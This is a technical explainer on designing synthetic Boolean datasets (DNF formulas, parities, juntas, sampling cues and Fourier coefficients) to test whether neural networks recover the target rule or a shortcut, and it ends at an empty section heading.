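# Constructing Synthetic Boolean Datasets to Test Whether Neural Networks Recover Target Concepts

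## Boolean concepts, training examples and shortcuts

A synthetic Boolean dataset is a collection of strings of true and false values, each paired with a label that an experimenter computed from a logical formula. Researchers use these datasets to train neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit the labelled examples. The experimenter knows the exact rule behind the labels, whereas nobody can write down such a rule for photographs or ordinary text. The experimenter can therefore check whether a trained network follows the formula or a different rule that gives the same answers on the training examples.

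*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) points to growing evidence that networks trained by gradient descent (the standard method, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error) can fit their data or exploit statistical regularities without recovering the rule behind the task.

### Assignments, formulas and labels

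A Boolean variable is either true (1) or false (0). An assignment gives a value to every variable. In *Learning Decision Lists*, Rivest (1987) uses three variables for heavy, red and edible, so the assignment 011 describes an object that is red and edible but not heavy. A Boolean formula maps each assignment to 1 or 0. Assignments mapped to 1 are positive examples of the concept, and the others are negative examples. The target formula is the one the experimenter uses to label the data, and the target concept is what the network should learn from those labels, normally the whole formula.

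A literal is a variable or its negation, such as $x_3$ or $\neg x_3$ (which is true when $x_3$ is 0), and a clause is a group of literals. In disjunctive normal form (DNF), AND joins the literals inside a clause and OR joins the clauses, so one fully satisfied clause makes the whole formula true. Conjunctive normal form (CNF) swaps AND and OR, so every clause needs at least one true literal. The assignment 1000 ($x_1 = 1$ and the other variables 0) satisfies the CNF formula $(x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge (\neg x_3 \vee x_4)$, because $x_1$ and $\neg x_3$ are both true, but it fails the DNF formula $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (\neg x_3 \wedge x_4)$, because $x_2$ and $x_4$ are both false. Rivest calls an AND-group a "term" and keeps "clause" for an OR-group, and *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) also defines a clause as an OR of literals, but work on trained networks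 often uses "clause" for AND-groups too.

A truth table lists every assignment together with its label. With two variables it has four rows:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

XOR is the two-variable case of parity, the function that is true when an odd number of its variables are 1. For example, parity is true for 111 and false for 110. Flipping any one variable changes the output of a parity function, whereas flipping one variable of a four-literal AND changes the output only when the other three literals are true.

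One formula will serve as the example throughout:

$$f = C_1 \vee C_2 \vee C_3 \vee C_4$$

Each $C$ is a clause that joins four consecutive variables by AND:

| Clause | Literals |
|---|---|
| $C_1$ | $x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4$ |
| $C_2$ | $x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8$ |
| $C_3$ | $x_9 \wedge x_{10} \wedge x_{11} \wedge x_{12}$ |
| $C_4$ | $x_{13} \wedge x_{14} \wedge x_{15} \wedge x_{16}$ |

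The formula has 16 variables, four in each of its four clauses, with no negations and no variable used twice. Its truth table has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ rows. Each clause is false for 15 of the 16 settings of its variables, so all four are false on $15^4 = 50{,}625$ rows. That leaves 14,911 positive rows, about 23 percent.

In the definition Ghoukasian and Kratsios use, a variable is relevant if flipping it changes the label on at least one assignment. All 16 variables of $f$ are relevant. A variable can appear in a formula without being relevant. For example, $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge \neg x_2)$ contains $x_2$ but always equals $x_1$. If the experimenter pads the input with four variables that do not affect $f$, $x_{17}$ to $x_{20}$, those are irrelevant. A variable is active in an example when its value there is 1. So $x_{17}$ can be active even though it is irrelevant, and $x_1$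 is still relevant in an example where it is 0. The Hamming weight of an example is its number of active variables, so 0110 has weight 2.

A shortcut is a rule other than the target formula that predicts the label well on the training distribution, which is the mix of examples the experimenter's sampling procedure produces. Suppose every positive training example satisfies the first clause of $f$ and every negative one has $x_1 = 0$. Then a network that answers with the value of $x_1$ has no training error left to correct.

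### A network that computes the formula

A DNF formula already has the shape of a small network. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) treats it as two layers, with a row of AND nodes feeding a single OR node. Ordinary neurons can do the same job with arithmetic. The usual kind is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the first clause of $f$, give weight 1 to $x_1$ through $x_4$, weight 0 to the other twelve inputs, and set the bias to −3:

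$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 3)$$

The neuron outputs 1 when all four variables are active, and its bias keeps the output at 0 when three or fewer are. Three more neurons handle the remaining clauses in the same way, and the output unit adds the four results. This sum is the number of satisfied clauses, so the network outputs "true" whenever it exceeds 0.5.

When the active variables are $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, x_5$ and $x_9$, the clause sums are 4, 1, 1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 1, and the answer is true. When the active variables are $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_5, x_9$ and $x_{13}$, the sums are 3, 1, 1 and 1, every neuron outputs 0, and the answer is false. Both inputs have Hamming weight 6, so a network that only counted active variables could not distinguish them. The second input is a near miss, a negative example that falls one literal short of satisfying a clause.

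Ghoukasian and Kratsios give exact ReLU constructions of this kind for AND, OR and XOR. Their OR is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, where $s$ is the sum of the inputs, which caps the result at 1 however many clauses hold. Their AND and OR each use one hidden layer of two neurons for any number of inputs, while their XOR (parity) of $r$ inputs uses two layers and $r$ hidden neurons.

Training does not start from hand-picked weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) train networks on formulas of this form and describe a softer version of the clause neuron. It has four positive weights, a negative bias strong enough to keep it inactive until all four variables are active, and a positive weight to the output. In trained networks, several clauses can also share the same neurons.

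### Three meanings of "recovering the concept"

The claim that a network learned $f$ can mean, at its weakest, that the network correctly labels fresh examples drawn by the same sampling procedure as the training data. Ordinary test accuracy measures this. A stronger claim is that the network labels every assignment correctly. Truth-table accuracy measures this as the share of all $2^n$ rows on which the network and the formula agree. (Ghoukasian and Kratsios report its complement, the truth-table error.) The strongest claim is that the network's internal structure matches the formula, with identifiable parts that detect each clause and a part that combines their outputs by OR.

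A network can have high test accuracy and still be wrong on most of the truth table. Suppose an experimenter builds each positive example by activating only the four variables of one clause, and each negative example by activating only three variables of one clause. Every positive example then has Hamming weight 4, and every negative example has Hamming weight 3. The rule "answer true when at least four variables are active" is 100 percent accurate on this data and on any new data built the same way, and a single neuron that sums all 16 inputs can implement it. On the full truth table, the rule is right on the 14,911 positive rows, which all have at least four active variables, and on the 697 rows with three or fewer. It is wrong on the other 49,928 rows, so its truth-table accuracy is 24 percent, compared with 77 percent for a network that always answers "false".

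Real experiments sample more carefully, but the distinction still affects how to read their results. Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, trained small networks on formulas that encode graph-colouring and clique-finding problems and found mean accuracies very close to 100 percent. The share of formulas learned without any test errors was often lower, around 65 percent for three-colouring problems on the smallest and largest graphs. The study counted errors only on held-out samples from a dataset that aimed for just 500 positive examples per formula, and many of the formulas had far too many variables for anyone to check the whole truth table.

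Even when a network's outputs are correct on every input, they do not show how it computes $f$. Choosing one variable from each clause of $f$ in every possible way gives an equivalent CNF formula with $4^4 = 256$ clauses, beginning with $(x_1 \vee x_5 \vee x_9 \vee x_{13})$. Rivest notes that this kind of rewriting works for any DNF formula. A network organised around those 256 clauses would give the same outputs as one organised around the four clauses of $f$, and so would a network with one neuron for each of the 14,911 positive rows.

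The inference in the other direction, from clean weights to correct outputs, is less reliable than it looks. If we change each bias in the hand-built network above from −3 to −2.8, the weights still show four clean clause neurons and an output that adds them. But a clause with three active variables now adds 0.2 to the output, and three such clauses add 0.6, enough to cross the threshold. The network is wrong on 3,072 rows, nearly 5 percent of the table. Every one of those rows has at least nine active variables, so a test set of examples with fewer active variables would miss the fault.

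A structure that people can read may also be the wrong structure. Ghoukasian and Kratsios train a network by first inferring a logical circuit from examples and then converting it exactly into a ReLU network, so the logical role of every module is known from the start. In one test, the target depended on 8 of 23 variables and the method had 4,000 examples. The resulting network agreed with the target on only 61 percent of test assignments, where guessing would give about 50 percent. In an easier setting, with 8 relevant variables out of 15 and circuit pieces allowed to use exactly 8 variables each, an equally legible network agreed on 99 percent.

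### Why researchers use Boolean data, and what it leaves out

The approach is older than deep learning. The near miss goes back to Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, on a program that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. *Vision and Description*, an account from the same laboratory, describes how the program learned what an arch is. After seeing a correct arch, it was shown a scene whose two supports touched, was told this was not an arch, and added a rule against contact. It then learned from a scene without the support relations that support is required. Valiant's 1984 paper on learnability, which Tavares and colleagues quote, proposed representing concepts as Boolean functions, and Rivest worked in that framework. *Boolean Feature Discovery in Empirical Learning* (Pagallo and Haussler, 1990) tested decision-tree methods on small random DNF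 functions. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) compared many learning algorithms on artificial tasks with six categorical features, in what the UCI Machine Learning Repository calls a first international comparison of its kind.

Boolean formulas still appeal to researchers for much the same reasons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call them a laboratory for studying neural networks: examples are very easy to generate, familiar problems such as overfitting still appear, and the experimenter controls how many features there are and how they interact. Kong and colleagues vary difficulty in two separate ways, adding clauses to give the network more to represent or removing neurons to give it less room. The set of inputs is also finite, so, as Rivest remarks, any Boolean function can in principle be learned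 by waiting until every assignment has appeared. The interesting question is therefore how few examples and how little computation are enough.

A finite truth table can still be too large to check in full. Sixteen variables give 65,536 rows, which a computer can run through almost instantly, but 32 variables give more than four billion. Ghoukasian and Kratsios test targets with up to 15 variables on the full table and larger targets on a random sample of 131,072 assignments. A bad network can score well on a random sample when positive rows are rare. If the target is a single AND of ten variables, a network that always outputs "false" is right on 99.9 percent of assignments.

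The larger omission is the work of constructing the variables, which Boolean datasets supply ready-made. Rivest assumes that the given variables are enough to define the concept precisely, but a network that classifies photographs receives pixels and has to build a feature such as "has wheels" before it can combine it with others. Many everyday concepts also have no agreed formula, and their features overlap and depend on one another, whereas Kong and colleagues deliberately use each variable in only one clause to avoid overlap. They restrict their claims to small models in controlled settings and leave transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to future work. Adler and colleagues speculate that an approximate form of Boolean logic may be central to many complex computations in neural networks, but experiments that use only Boolean targets can provide little evidence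 about whether this is true.

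## Choosing the target formula and the relevant variables

The formula determines which mistakes an experiment can reveal. Learning the running example $f$ requires a network to identify which variables are grouped together, because activating $x_1$ to $x_4$ always makes the label true, while activating only $x_1$, $x_5$, $x_9$ and $x_{13}$ does not. Other families of formulas test other abilities, and some are much harder to learn by gradient descent than others of the same size.

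### Families of formulas

In a disjoint-clause DNF, no variable appears twice. Adler and colleagues used the smallest version, pairing 16 variables at random to form eight clauses, $(x_3 \wedge x_{11}) \vee (x_9 \wedge x_{13}) \vee \dots$ Each variable has exactly one partner, so there is only one correct way to group the variables. When clauses share variables, as in $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3)$, a network can no longer sort the variables into separate groups. Adler and colleagues' larger targets allow such overlaps because their clauses, between 2 and 64 of them with four literals each, are drawn at random from only 32 variables.

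If a DNF has no negations, activating one more variable can never turn a true label false, so a network that treats every active variable as evidence for "true" always has the direction of the variable's effect right. This is no longer so when each clause has a negated literal, as in $(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge \neg x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge \neg x_8)$. Adler and colleagues also trained networks on formulas of this shape.

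A network trained on a CNF target, such as $(x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge (x_3 \vee x_4)$, does not necessarily learn OR-detectors that feed an AND. Adler and colleagues expected this structure when they trained a network on a CNF of eight two-literal clauses. The trained network instead had neurons that detected violated clauses, and any one violation pushed the output towards "false". The two structures are logically equivalent, because a CNF is false exactly when all the literals of some clause are false, which is a DNF condition.

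A $k$-junta is any function that depends on only $k$ of the $n$ variables:

$$g(x) = \phi(x_{i_1}, \dots, x_{i_k})$$

Here $\phi$ can be any of the $2^{2^k}$ truth tables on $k$ variables. A randomly chosen $\phi$ usually has no simple clauses to find, so the network has to locate the relevant variables and learn a small table. Sparse parity and majority are juntas with very regular tables. For a set $B$ of $k$ relevant variables, parity is $\sum_{i \in B} x_i \bmod 2$, and majority (with $k$ odd) is true when $\sum_{i \in B} x_i > k/2$. Majority tests whether a network can count how many relevant variables are true while ignoring the rest, and parity tests whether it can find variables that don't help predict the label individually.

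A staircase function adds up parities of growing size. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, multiplying bits gives their parity, and a three-step staircase is

$$s(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

An experimenter who needs a true/false label can use the sign of $s$. The value of $x_1$ alone predicts that sign on six of the eight assignments, so a network can learn $x_1$ first and then build the larger products from it. This staircase property, which parity lacks, comes from work by Abbe and colleagues. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) describes it as a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for gradient descent to learn a sparse function with a two-layer network.

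### What the design parameters change

If a DNF has $c$ clauses of $w$ literals each and no two clauses have a variable in common, the fraction of positive rows in its truth table is $1-(1-2^{-w})^c$. This fraction falls as $w$ increases and rises as $c$ increases.

Sensitivity measures how often one flipped bit changes the label. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, use the standard definition:

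$$I[g] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_x\big(g(x) \neq g(x^{\oplus i})\big)$$

Here $x$ is a uniformly random assignment and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same assignment with bit $i$ flipped. The sum is the average number of single flips that would change the label, so it can exceed 1. In a disjoint-clause DNF, flipping a variable changes the label only when the other $w-1$ literals in its clause are true and every other clause is false, so the sum equals $cw \cdot 2^{-(w-1)}(1-2^{-w})^{c-1}$.

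| Target | Relevant variables | Positive rows | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clauses of 2 literals | 8 | 68% | 1.69 |
| 4 clauses of 3 literals | 12 | 41% | 2.01 |
| 4 clauses of 4 literals ($f$) | 16 | 23% | 1.65 |
| 4 clauses of 8 literals | 32 | 1.6% | 0.25 |
| 8 clauses of 4 literals | 32 | 40% | 2.55 |
| Majority of 5 | 5 | 50% | 1.88 |
| Parity of 4 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| Parity of 16 | 16 | 50% | 16 |

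Adding irrelevant variables changes none of these numbers, and neither does negating literals in a disjoint-clause formula.

The share of positive examples is a poor guide to how hard a formula is to learn. On average, a fraction $(7/8)^c$ of assignments satisfy a random CNF with $c$ clauses of three literals each, so with 20 variables and 90 clauses, only about six of the roughly one million assignments do. Tavares and colleagues found that smaller formulas seemed harder to learn, possibly because they have fewer positive examples. But random 3-CNFs with few clauses per variable were harder than those with many, even though they have many more positive examples.

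Gradient descent needs some part of the target to predict the label before the network has learned the rest. Activating $x_1$ in $f$ raises the chance of a positive label from 18 to 28 percent, and activating one relevant variable in a majority of five raises it from 31 to 69 percent. In a parity, knowing all the relevant variables except one still gives only a 50 percent chance of guessing the label. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, cite a proof that for parities the gradient contains almost no information about the target. They also show that a simplified transformer can learn the parity if it is trained on a chain of two-variable steps with feedback on each. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) connects the difficulty to the starting weights, because a target that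 has almost no correlation with an untrained network's output must be built mainly from parities of many variables.

Peters and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time) reliably learned a majority of 5 variables hidden among 40 from 2,000 clean examples. However, LSTMs generally fail on sparse parities once there are more than 20 variables.

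Paren measured how the difficulty grows with input length $d$, using parities of half the input bits. A plain feed-forward network learned them reliably up to $d = 16$ from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, and up to $d = 22$ from 80,000. A transformer given 10,000 training updates failed at $d = 18$ with both 2,400 and 80,000 examples. With 2,400, it reached 99 percent accuracy on the training data but 54 percent on new data, so it had fitted the training data with some other function. With 80,000, it reached only 51 percent on the training data, but 100,000 updates brought it to 100 percent on both training and new data. A chance-level test score can therefore mean that the network learned the wrong rule or that training stopped too early, and the experimenter needs the training accuracy to tell which.

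The number of clauses also has to suit the size of the network. In Adler and colleagues' experiments with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons, training errors began to appear when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. Deeper targets can also be hard to learn. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026), networks trained by gradient descent on data from random logic circuits showed no sign of reaching 100 percent test accuracy.

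### How many functions fit the examples

A training set of $m$ distinct labelled assignments fixes $m$ of the $2^n$ rows of the truth table. The remaining rows can take any values, so $2^{2^n - m}$ functions fit the data perfectly (Andrecut, 2017, *On the inherent competition between valid and spurious inductive inferences*).

If the target is $x_1 \wedge x_2$ and there are three variables, $x_3$ is irrelevant. Suppose the training set contains four of the eight assignments, with 111 and 110 labelled positive and 001 and 000 labelled negative. Then $2^4 = 16$ functions fit, including $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1 \wedge x_2$, $x_1 \vee x_2$ and the majority of all three variables. Adding 100 as a negative example rules out $x_1$ and $x_1 \vee x_2$, and adding 011 as a negative rules out $x_2$ and the majority. Four functions still fit, including $x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$, which depends on the irrelevant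 variable. Identifying the target requires the labels of both 101 and 010. Because $f$ has 16 variables, 20,000 distinct examples still leave $2^{45{,}536}$ functions that fit.

Most of those functions are arbitrary truth tables that follow no simple rule. Short false rules are more easily mistaken for the target, and irrelevant variables create many of them. Suppose there are ten examples with evenly split labels. A rule that uses only irrelevant variables matches each label with probability 1/2, so it matches all ten with probability 1/1,024. Twenty irrelevant variables allow 760 different two-literal AND-rules, of which 0.7 on average will fit by chance. A thousand irrelevant variables allow about two million such rules, of which about 1,950 will fit. Ten more examples reduce that number to about two. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate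 rules, but if a dataset is small and has many irrelevant variables, many false rules will fit it by chance.

A learner can also work by elimination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an algorithm that lists every possible clause of $k$ literals and deletes each one that is true on a negative example. A clause of the target DNF is never true on a negative example, so the algorithm never deletes it. With 20 variables there are 9,120 three-literal clauses, and the algorithm deletes 1,140 of them after the first negative example.

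Andrecut measured how well short rules can fit labels by chance. He generated 50 random variables and unrelated random labels, then ran a greedy search for a short DNF that matched the labels. With clauses of up to three literals, the search could match about 20 random labels with 98 percent average agreement. With single-literal clauses, it could match about six. He then produced labels from one to four real clauses. The search still matched the labels very well, but it found the right clauses less often as their number increased. Andrecut used greedy search rather than gradient descent, but the excess of rules that fit is a property of the data, so it affects any learner.

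### Why networks prefer simple functions

A trained network ends up with one of the many functions that fit. One explanation of its choice starts before training. Let $P(g)$ be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function $g$. If we kept only the random networks that happen to fit the training set $S$, the probability of each fitting function would be

$$P(g \mid S) = \frac{P(g)}{\sum_{h \text{ fits } S} P(h)}$$

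Gradient descent does not sample networks this way, but if it finds functions in roughly these proportions, trained networks will be biased toward the same functions as untrained ones.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that even a single neuron with random weights and no bias term is much more likely to compute some functions than others. The neuron outputs "true" when its weighted sum is positive. The number of assignments it labels true is equally likely to be any value from 0 to $2^n - 1$, because for given weight sizes, each of the $2^n$ ways to choose the signs produces a different count. Only one function labels nothing true, while a great many label about half the table true, so each lopsided function gets a much larger share of the probability. With seven variables, the always-false function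 has probability 1/128. If all $2^{128}$ Boolean functions were equally likely, it would have probability $3 \times 10^{-39}$. Among $10^8$ random weight settings for seven-variable networks, functions whose 128 outputs were hard to compress were never common. Adding a hidden layer of 64 neurons made the bias stronger.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a bias affects what trained networks learn. The study trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 assignments of seven variables until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. Starting from larger random weights weakened the networks' bias. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly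 biased ones on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex targets. Across 1,000 training runs per target, the function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network typically found more complex ones.

They explain this by the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Complex functions are therefore more likely overall unless the probability of each one falls just as fast. That probability does fall fast enough in the strongly biased network but not in the weakly biased one, even though the simplest functions there were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function. The bias helps only with targets that suit it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the more general point that every learning method has restrictive assumptions, and one has to ask which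 data they are appropriate for.

### Networks that correspond exactly to DNF formulas

Compressibility is a rough measure of simplicity with no direct link to a network's weights. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) establishes an exact link by restricting the weights. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes the construction more fully. Each first-layer weight is 1, −1 or 0, meaning that the clause contains the variable, contains its negation, or leaves it out. The bias is 1 minus the number of +1 weights, which gives −3 for each clause of $f$, as in the hand-built network. The second layer again takes the OR of the clauses, but it can also negate the result. Each setting of the weights corresponds to one DNF formula, apart from the order of the neurons.

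The complexity of a function is then the number of literals in its shortest DNF, which equals the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights needed to compute it. For $f$ this is 16. A parity of $k$ variables needs $k \cdot 2^{k-1}$ literals, so a parity of only four variables needs 32, and one of seven needs 448.

Four input variables allow 65,536 Boolean functions, and $10^8$ random weight settings produced all but 631 of them. Constant functions were the most frequent. Parities were rarer than other functions with equally long DNFs, so DNF length alone does not determine how probable a function is.

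For the training experiments, the team used seven variables and 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the 128 assignments. Gradient descent does not work directly on weights limited to three values, so they used a random search that mostly accepts changes that reduce the error. The search eventually learned parities of up to four variables but never got above chance on parities of six or seven. Adding weight decay, here a penalty on every non-zero weight, greatly improved results on parities of up to four variables. On the four-variable parity, the network found exactly the shortest DNF, which has eight clauses. On the seven-variable parity, more training examples made test accuracy worse, probably because a learner biased towards simple functions tends to give similar assignments the same label, whereas in a full parity changing any one bit flips the label. A greedy search meant to resemble gradient descent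 gave similar learning curves, but Mingard acknowledges that neither method captures everything about ordinary training and that the experiments are feasible only for small $n$.

### Choosing a target that has simpler rivals

If the target is the simplest function that fits the training data, a network biased towards simple functions will tend to find it. Success then confirms the bias but is only weak evidence that the network can recover target concepts in general. A harder test uses training data where a simpler rule also fits most or all of the labels, then evaluates the network on inputs where that rule and the target disagree. In the three-variable case above, both $x_1$ and $x_1 \wedge x_2$ fit the first four examples, and the network's output on 100 shows which it learned.

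The target must also be one the network can learn when no simpler predictive features are present. Paren combined one perfectly predictive parity with five simpler features that were each right 60 percent of the time. Networks trained on 8,000 examples fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the parity once it spanned 10 to 14 bits. A failure on an even larger parity would be hard to interpret, because the network might have failed even without the simpler features.

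Which functions are simple depends on the network. The rule "at least four of the 16 variables are active" needs 7,280 literals as a DNF, compared with 16 for $f$, so it is extremely complex for the discrete networks above. An ordinary network can compute it with a single neuron. An experimenter who ranked the alternatives to $f$ from shortest to longest DNF would put this rule near the end, although gradient descent can find it easily.

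## How a sampling rule gives away the label

A uniform sample, drawn with a fair coin toss for each variable, favours no assignment over another. It still contains cues, which are properties simpler than the formula $f$ that change the chance of a positive label. The number of active variables is one such cue, because the labels come from $f$, and $f$ is true more often when more variables are active.

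### Cues in a uniform sample

A uniform sample has the same share of positives as the truth table, $1-(15/16)^4$ or 22.8 percent, so a network that always answers "false" is right 77.2 percent of the time. Knowing the value of one variable changes the odds. If $x_1$ is active, the first clause needs only its other three variables, which are all active with probability 1/8. If $x_1$ is inactive, only the other three clauses can make the label true:

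$$\Pr(f=1 \mid x_1=1) = 1-\tfrac{7}{8}\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^3 = 27.9\%$$

$$\Pr(f=1 \mid x_1=0) = 1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^3 = 17.6\%$$

The same two numbers hold for all 16 variables.

Hamming weight is a much stronger cue. Of the $\binom{16}{4} = 1{,}820$ assignments with four active variables, only four fill a clause, which is 0.2 percent. At weight 8, there are four choices of clause to fill and $\binom{12}{4} = 495$ ways to place the other four active variables, for a total of 1,980 combinations. Six assignments fill two clauses and are counted twice, so 1,974 of the 12,870 assignments are positive, or 15.3 percent. At weight 12, four variables are inactive, and the label is false only if each clause contains one of them. This happens in $4^4 = 256$ of 1,820 assignments, so the other 85.9 percent are positive.

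| Active variables | Assignments | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,820 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 8,008 | 264 | 3.3% |
| 8 | 12,870 | 1,974 | 15.3% |
| 10 | 8,008 | 3,528 | 44.1% |
| 11 | 4,368 | 2,832 | 64.8% |
| 12 | 1,820 | 1,564 | 85.9% |
| 13 or more | 697 | 697 | 100% |

The best rule that uses only the weight predicts "true" when at least 11 variables are active, and it is correct on 82.3 percent of the truth table.

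Discarding negative examples until the labels are split evenly lowers the score of "always false" to 50 percent, but it makes the other cues more useful. Each relevant variable is active in 61.3 percent of positive examples and 46.7 percent of negative ones, so answering with the value of $x_1$ is right 57.3 percent of the time. Answering "true" when at least nine variables are active is right 75 percent of the time.

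### Measuring cues with parities

Fourier analysis of Boolean functions puts all these cues on one scale, by comparing the label with the parity of every possible set of variables. For a set $S$, let $\chi_S$ be true when an odd number of the variables in $S$ are active. The Fourier coefficient of $f$ on $S$ is the share of assignments on which $f$ and $\chi_S$ agree, minus the share on which they disagree:

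$$\hat f(S) = \Pr(f = \chi_S) - \Pr(f \neq \chi_S)$$

O'Donnell (2021) derives this by coding true as −1 and false as +1, so that the coefficient is the average of the product $f(x)\chi_S(x)$. The label always matches the parity $\chi_S$ if the coefficient is 1, and matches it exactly half the time if the coefficient is 0. The parity of the empty set is always false, so its coefficient is the share of negatives minus the share of positives, which is 0.545 for our $f$. For a single variable under uniform sampling, the coefficient is the difference between the two conditional probabilities above, $0.279 - 0.176 = 0.103$.

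The AND of two variables agrees with $x_1$ on three of its four rows, so that coefficient is 1/2. It agrees with the XOR on only one row, which gives −1/2. In general, the always-false function agrees with any non-empty parity on exactly half the rows, so its coefficient is 0. An AND of $k$ variables differs from it only on the row where all $k$ are true, which shifts the coefficient by $2/2^k$. Every non-empty set of the AND's variables therefore has a coefficient of size $2^{1-k}$, positive for sets of odd size and negative for sets of even size. This is 1/8 for a four-literal clause alone and 1/512 for a ten-literal clause. An AND has cues at every order, including single variables, but they halve in size with each added variable.

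By contrast, two different parities agree on exactly half of all assignments, so a parity of $k$ variables has a coefficient of 1 on the set of those $k$ variables and 0 on every other set.

In $f$, pairs of variables reveal more than single variables. Two active variables from the same clause raise the chance of a positive label to 38.2 percent, and two from different clauses raise it to 32.7 percent. The Fourier coefficients separate the two kinds of pair far more clearly, because they exclude each variable's separate contribution. All 24 pairs within a clause have a coefficient of −0.103, and all 96 pairs across clauses have one of 0.007, so measuring these coefficients is enough to tell which variables share a clause.

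*Exploiting Product Distributions to Identify Relevant Variables of Correlation Immune Functions* (Hellerstein, Rosell and colleagues, 2009) uses a bound for single variables which implies that about 5,000 uniform examples are enough to separate the 16 relevant variables from the four irrelevant ones with 95 percent confidence. Applying the same reasoning to all 190 pairs of the 20 variables shows that fewer than 7,000 examples are enough.

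The squared coefficients also measure how much of the label's variance a simple model can explain. They add up to 1, and those for non-empty sets add up to the label's variance. Single variables account for 24 percent of the variance of $f$, and adding pairs raises this to 61 percent. For a parity of 16 variables, sets of 15 or fewer variables account for none of the variance.

### Functions without low-order cues

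A function is correlation-immune of order $m$ if its label is statistically independent of every set of up to $m$ variables. Equivalently, all its Fourier coefficients on sets of one to $m$ variables are zero. The idea comes from cryptography. *Learning Bayesian Network Structure from Correlation-Immune Data* (2012) explains that such functions protect ciphers against attackers who look for statistical links between the output and the key. A parity of $n$ variables has order $n-1$. On three variables, the function that is true when all its bits are equal has order 1. A quarter of assignments are positive whatever the value of $x_1$, but half are positive when $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal 1.

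Few functions have this property. Hellerstein and colleagues report about $5 \times 10^{14}$ correlation-immune functions of six variables, roughly one in 37,000 of all six-variable functions. A non-constant formula without negations is never correlation-immune, because each of its relevant variables has a non-zero coefficient. An experimenter who wants a plain DNF as the target therefore has to change the sampling, rather than the formula, to avoid single-variable cues. *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026) presents Fon-Der-Flaass's theorem that a non-constant function of $n$ variables has correlation-immunity order at most $2n/3 - 1$ if its truth table is not half positive. For 16 variables, the order is at most 9.

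Correlation immunity is defined for uniform sampling, and a different sampling rule can destroy it. If each variable is active with probability $p$, the chance that a parity of $k$ variables is positive differs by $(1-2p)^{k-1}$ between examples with $x_1$ active and examples with $x_1$ inactive. This gap is zero at $p = 1/2$. At $p = 1/4$, the chances are 56 and 44 percent for a parity of four variables, but for a parity of 16 the gap is only 0.00003. Changing $p$ can also remove a cue. Under uniform sampling, the function "exactly two of three variables are active" is positive 50 percent of the time with $x_1$ active and 25 percent without, but at $p = 2/3$ both figures are 4/9. Hellerstein and colleagues prove that any non-constant function of $r$ relevant variables has at most $r-1$ values of $p$ at which no single variable predicts the label.

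A biased sample can therefore make a hard target easy. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) gives every variable its own small random bias and proves that, with high probability, each relevant variable of a sparse function then has its own cue. It also proves that a two-layer ReLU network, trained by a simplified procedure, can learn any such function from a number of examples that grows roughly with the square of the input length. In the paper's experiment, the target was a sum of parities of one, three and six variables among 50 inputs. Without bias, the error dropped early and then plateaued, because only the first variable had a cue. Larger biases removed the plateau.

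Networks can learn some targets even when the sampling rule gives no cue to the label. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites results showing that ordinary networks can efficiently learn parities of a fixed size from uniform inputs, but fail when the numbers of relevant and irrelevant variables both grow with the input.

### Should a single variable ever predict the label?

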